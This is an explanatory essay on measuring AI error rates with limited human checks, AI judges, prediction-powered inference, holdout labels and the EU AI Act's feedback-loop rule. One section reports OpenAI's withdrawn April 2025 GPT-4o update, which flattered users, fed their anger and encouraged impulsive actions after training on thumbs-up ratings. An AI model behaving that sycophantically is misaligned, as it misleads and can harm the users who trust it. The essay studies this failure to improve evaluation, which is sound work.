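Fresh cases avoid the problem of reuse, but a company can usually afford to have people check only a small number. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random items from the 95,000 that the system passed automatically and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 0.3%, so the result is compatible with as many as 285 errors among the 95,000 items.

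For n checks without an error, the limit is approximately 3/n:

| Random items checked, no errors found | Upper limit on error rate | Errors possible in 95,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,850 |
| 300 | 1% | 950 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 285 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95 |

Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on what the errors are. It might be fine for misfiled letters but not for answers that recommend a dangerous dose.

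The limit also assumes that the reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only three-quarters of errors, the limit rises to 0.4%, or 380 errors. If they can't recognise a certain kind of error, the audit puts no limit on how common that kind is. A good overall result also doesn't guarantee a low error rate in every group. A sample of 1,000 divided equally among 20 languages has only 50 items per language, so finding no errors in one language still allows an error rate of about 6% there.

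### Combining a few human checks with many AI verdicts

AI verdicts cost much less than human ones and can be used to enlarge the sample, but on their own they can get even the order of two models wrong. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and A gets 5 more right while B gets 10 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 95 and B, the better model, scores 90, because a model loses a point each time it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when each model is right wherever the judge is right.

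A judge that agrees with people in most cases can still rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth in a share r of cases can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. With 95% agreement, one model's score could be 5 points too high and another's 5 points too low, so the judge might reverse the order of two models up to 10 points apart.

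Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human verdicts to correct the average of a large set of AI verdicts. If J is the judge's score for an output and H is the human score, both 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ Jᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Hⱼ − Jⱼ).

The first sum covers N outputs that only the judge has scored. The second covers n randomly chosen outputs that both the judge and a person have scored, and it measures the judge's average error.

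In an invented example, an AI judge passes 92% of 50,000 outputs. The judge and human reviewers then both check another 400. The judge passes 370 (92.5%) and the reviewers pass 350 (87.5%), so the judge's pass rate is 5 points too high. Subtracting 5 points from 92% gives an estimated pass rate of 87% for the 50,000 outputs.

The AI verdicts alone would have given 92%, with a margin of error of only about 0.2 points. More AI verdicts would shrink that margin but leave the estimate wrong. The 400 human verdicts alone would have given 87.5%, with a margin of about 3.2 points. If the judge and the people disagreed on 36 of the 400 outputs, the combined estimate has a margin of about 2.9 points, so adding the 50,000 AI verdicts improved the precision only slightly.

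A refinement gives the AI verdicts more weight when they track the human ones closely and less when they don't. It would reduce the margin here to about 2.8 points. In theory, the method with the best weight is always at least as precise as using the human verdicts alone, but in practice the company has to estimate that weight from the data.

### Why AI verdicts can't replace many human ones

Dorner and colleagues prove that this small improvement isn't a weakness of the particular method. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, n human labels can be worth at most

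n/(1 − ρ²)

human labels used alone. A correlation of 0.5 makes each label worth at most 1.33, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it worth at most 5.3. In the example with 400 checks, ρ is about 0.52, so 400 labels are worth at most about 550.

The main theorem shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most 0.5, so adding the judge's scores to a set of human labels helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

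Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge misgrades 100 of its answers. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model does.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | What 400 human labels are worth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects 100 correct answers and catches every wrong one | 0.44 | 720 |
| It rejects 50 correct answers and passes 50 wrong ones | 0.20 | 498 |
| It passes all 100 wrong answers | None | 400 |

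The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time in every row. Even in the best case, though, half of the answers it rejects are correct, so people still have to find out how many of its rejections are right. In the worst case, it passes every answer and provides no information.

The theorem assumes that every score is either right or wrong, that the human labels are correct, and that people label a random sample of the same kind of outputs that the judge scores. It also assumes that the method gives the right answer on average and does not use a model of which prompts are harder. Finally, it assumes that judging is about as difficult as the task itself, since otherwise a judge could easily be more accurate than the model it evaluates.

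A more accurate judge can save more labels. If it makes a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the limit for prediction-powered inference is 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth as many mistakes could make each label worth up to 20. This may be realistic for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or for small, cheap models. Dorner and colleagues also mention grouping cases before sampling to save more, but in their tests of the best models it rarely reduced the number of labels by more than half compared with ordinary grouped sampling.

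They tested the limit by measuring ρ on existing benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best possible gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, where the theorem doesn't require it. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' preferences as the truth, the best possible gain came close to two for some models but never reached it.

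Letting a judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the number of human labels needed fell by slightly more than a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, but by less than two for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. The theorem does not depend on the models, which are now old. If a company hopes to need fewer people and keeps improving a system with human corrections, but leaves its judge unchanged, the system may become better than the judge. The AI verdicts will then save at most half of the human labels.

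### Newer ways to correct a judge

Researchers have since tried to get more from each human label. Some estimate how often the judge passes bad outputs and rejects good ones, then use those error rates to correct its average score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which prediction-powered methods are more precise than such corrections.

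Another option is to use a method that is slightly wrong on average but gives less variable estimates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's error rates together with the system's failure rate, but keep the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. On tests that included toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method's average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

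AI verdicts alone are not enough to correct some biases. Suppose a judge usually prefers longer answers. The longer answers may be better, or the judge may favor length itself. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that no number of comparisons between fixed answers can distinguish these explanations. Correcting for length therefore requires an assumption about how length and quality are related.

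Xu and colleagues propose a test that uses a few trusted labels to check whether the correction improves the ranking before anyone relies on it. With at least ten trusted labels, the test never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions. They still put the upper limit on its error rate at 6%, presumably because the decisions came from far fewer independent sets of comparisons. Another solution is to write the same content at two lengths, so that any difference in the judge's preference must come from the presentation. The corrections made no difference for the leading models, but they helped five cheap judges a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from finding half of the five best answers to finding 82% of them.

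Developers can also choose more carefully which outputs people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that draws 20 random subsets of outputs and compares the judge's scores with those of other AI models. It then sends people the subset on which the judge agrees with the other models about as much as it does on the full set. Across 15 datasets, this gave better estimates of how closely the judge matched people than random selection did, and needed 32.5% fewer annotations. On one medical dataset, it saved up to $1,041.67. The method works only if agreement between models is a useful guide to agreement with people, so a mistake that all the models share could make the chosen subset look more representative than it is.

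These methods usefully reduce the number of human checks, but they all still need some and rely on the human labels being correct.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows what can happen when the same kind of human judgment is used in both training and testing. The company began releasing the update to ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter account, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

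According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ChatGPT update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong, but users sometimes favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

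Before the release, the company ran its usual automatic evaluations and gave the new version to a small number of users. In these trials, it compares versions using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style, but some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The measured results were good, and the company released the update despite these impressions, which it later called "the wrong call". On 27 April it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

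The trial collected new ratings rather than reusing the training data, but its users probably liked flattery for the same reasons as the users whose clicks had trained the model. A larger trial would have measured their approval more precisely without showing whether the answers were good for them. The testers applied a different standard, which OpenAI describes as a mix of its written principles and the testers' own judgment and taste.

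Testers' impressions need not always outweigh measurements. OpenAI does not say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and a vague worry is hard to act on. It has promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It also said it would add evaluations of sycophancy, which will help with this fault but will become less independent if developers tune models to pass them.

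### Training on every label or reserving some

The obvious objection to reserving human judgments is their cost. Unell and colleagues cite rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists. At the top rate, judging 400 cases at six minutes each would cost $20,000, and a developer may reasonably want to use all of those judgments to improve the system.

The share of training data lost by reserving labels depends on how many labels there are. A platform with 100,000 corrections can reserve 1,000 and lose only 1% of its training data. A hospital with 400 expert labels could reserve 200, half its data, and still have a margin of error of about 4 points if the system is right about 90% of the time. That margin might hide the improvement the hospital wants to measure.

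Cross-validation is a partial compromise. The developer trains on four-fifths of the labels and tests on the rest, then repeats this until every label has been used for testing. But Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have stopped their simulated analyst from overfitting, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the features and test the result.

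Hardt thinks attempts to restrict what data scientists do in practice are "ill-fated" and prefers tools like Thresholdout that make it safe to reuse a holdout set. This is sensible when the danger is repeated testing, but Thresholdout can't make the holdout labels safe to train on, so the developer still has to keep some labels out of training.

#### Mistakes in the labels

Mistakes in labels are often more damaging in a test than in training. Suppose a system gets 1% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and the people who label them independently get 3% wrong. The labels will disagree with the system on about 39 cases, so its error rate will appear to be 3.9%. More labels of the same quality would not bring that figure closer to 1%. In training, random mistakes can average out over many similar examples. A company with a few careful labels and many hasty ones should therefore reserve some of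 the careful ones for testing, even though its developers most want those for training.

Having a second expert review the 39 disagreements would remove most of the false errors with little work. It would not find cases where the system and the labeller made the same mistake, so the expert should also review some of the agreements.

#### Replacing old test cases

A company could keep labels out of training temporarily. For example, it could hold 1,200 test cases and replace the oldest 100 each month, so that each case would become training data after a year as a test. The developers would eventually get every label, but by then some might concern outputs that the system no longer produces. To tell whether a change in the score came from the system or from the new cases, the company could run the previous version on the new cases too.

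Sometimes a year is too long to wait. If the test reveals that a system recommends dangerous doses, the company should use those cases to fix the fault immediately. It can then reuse them to check that the fault hasn't returned, but it needs new cases to estimate how often the system gives dangerous advice.

#### Who should hold the test cases

The team that trains the system is a poor choice to hold the reserved judgments, because it can most easily use them in training and has the most to gain from a good score. A separate team could run the tests and report only the results. That team should also limit the number of tests or use something like Thresholdout, because the competitions Hardt describes show that secrecy is not enough if the trainers can request a score as often as they like.

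An outside organisation would be more credible to users and regulators, and its staff might not share the company's habits of judgment. But it would need access to the system and sometimes to private messages or medical records, and it might understand the cases less well than the company's own experts. If it runs the tests through the company's ordinary service, the test questions will end up in the company's logs, so the two would have to agree that nobody will train on them. For a system that sorts letters, a separate internal team is probably enough. The case for an outsider is much stronger when a wrong result could harm people who have no way to check it.

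### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) will require developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to do all they can to stop outputs that may be biased from affecting the system's later inputs. The Act calls this effect a feedback loop. Developers will also have to take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

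Suppose hiring software ranks applicants and recruiters interview only those near the top. If the software learns from the recruiters' decisions, its training data will have selective labels. An early bias against applicants with career breaks could then persist, because few of them would be interviewed, leaving little data to correct it. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such biases tend to increase gradually and can perpetuate discrimination.

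The developer could have recruiters assess a random sample of applications without seeing the software's ranking, and keep some of those assessments out of training. The rest would add recruiters' judgments of applicants the software would have rejected to the training data, and the developer could use the reserved assessments to check whether the bias had shrunk. Article 15(4) does not require any particular method, so a developer could choose a weaker measure and argue that it was appropriate.

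It is also unclear which systems "continue to learn". The phrase clearly covers software that updates itself while in use. Many companies instead collect corrections, retrain the model separately and release a new version every few weeks. This creates the same feedback loop, but a developer might argue that no single version learns after release. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found broader legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's rules on robustness and cybersecurity.

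The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the delay to the rules for high-risk systems became law on 27 July 2026. The version of Article 15 on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the final dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 15 will also require developers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use. It does not specify that the test cases must be kept out of training and tuning, although it directs the Commission to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, a buyer who sees an accuracy figure should ask which cases it came from, who labelled them and how often the developer had already tested on them.
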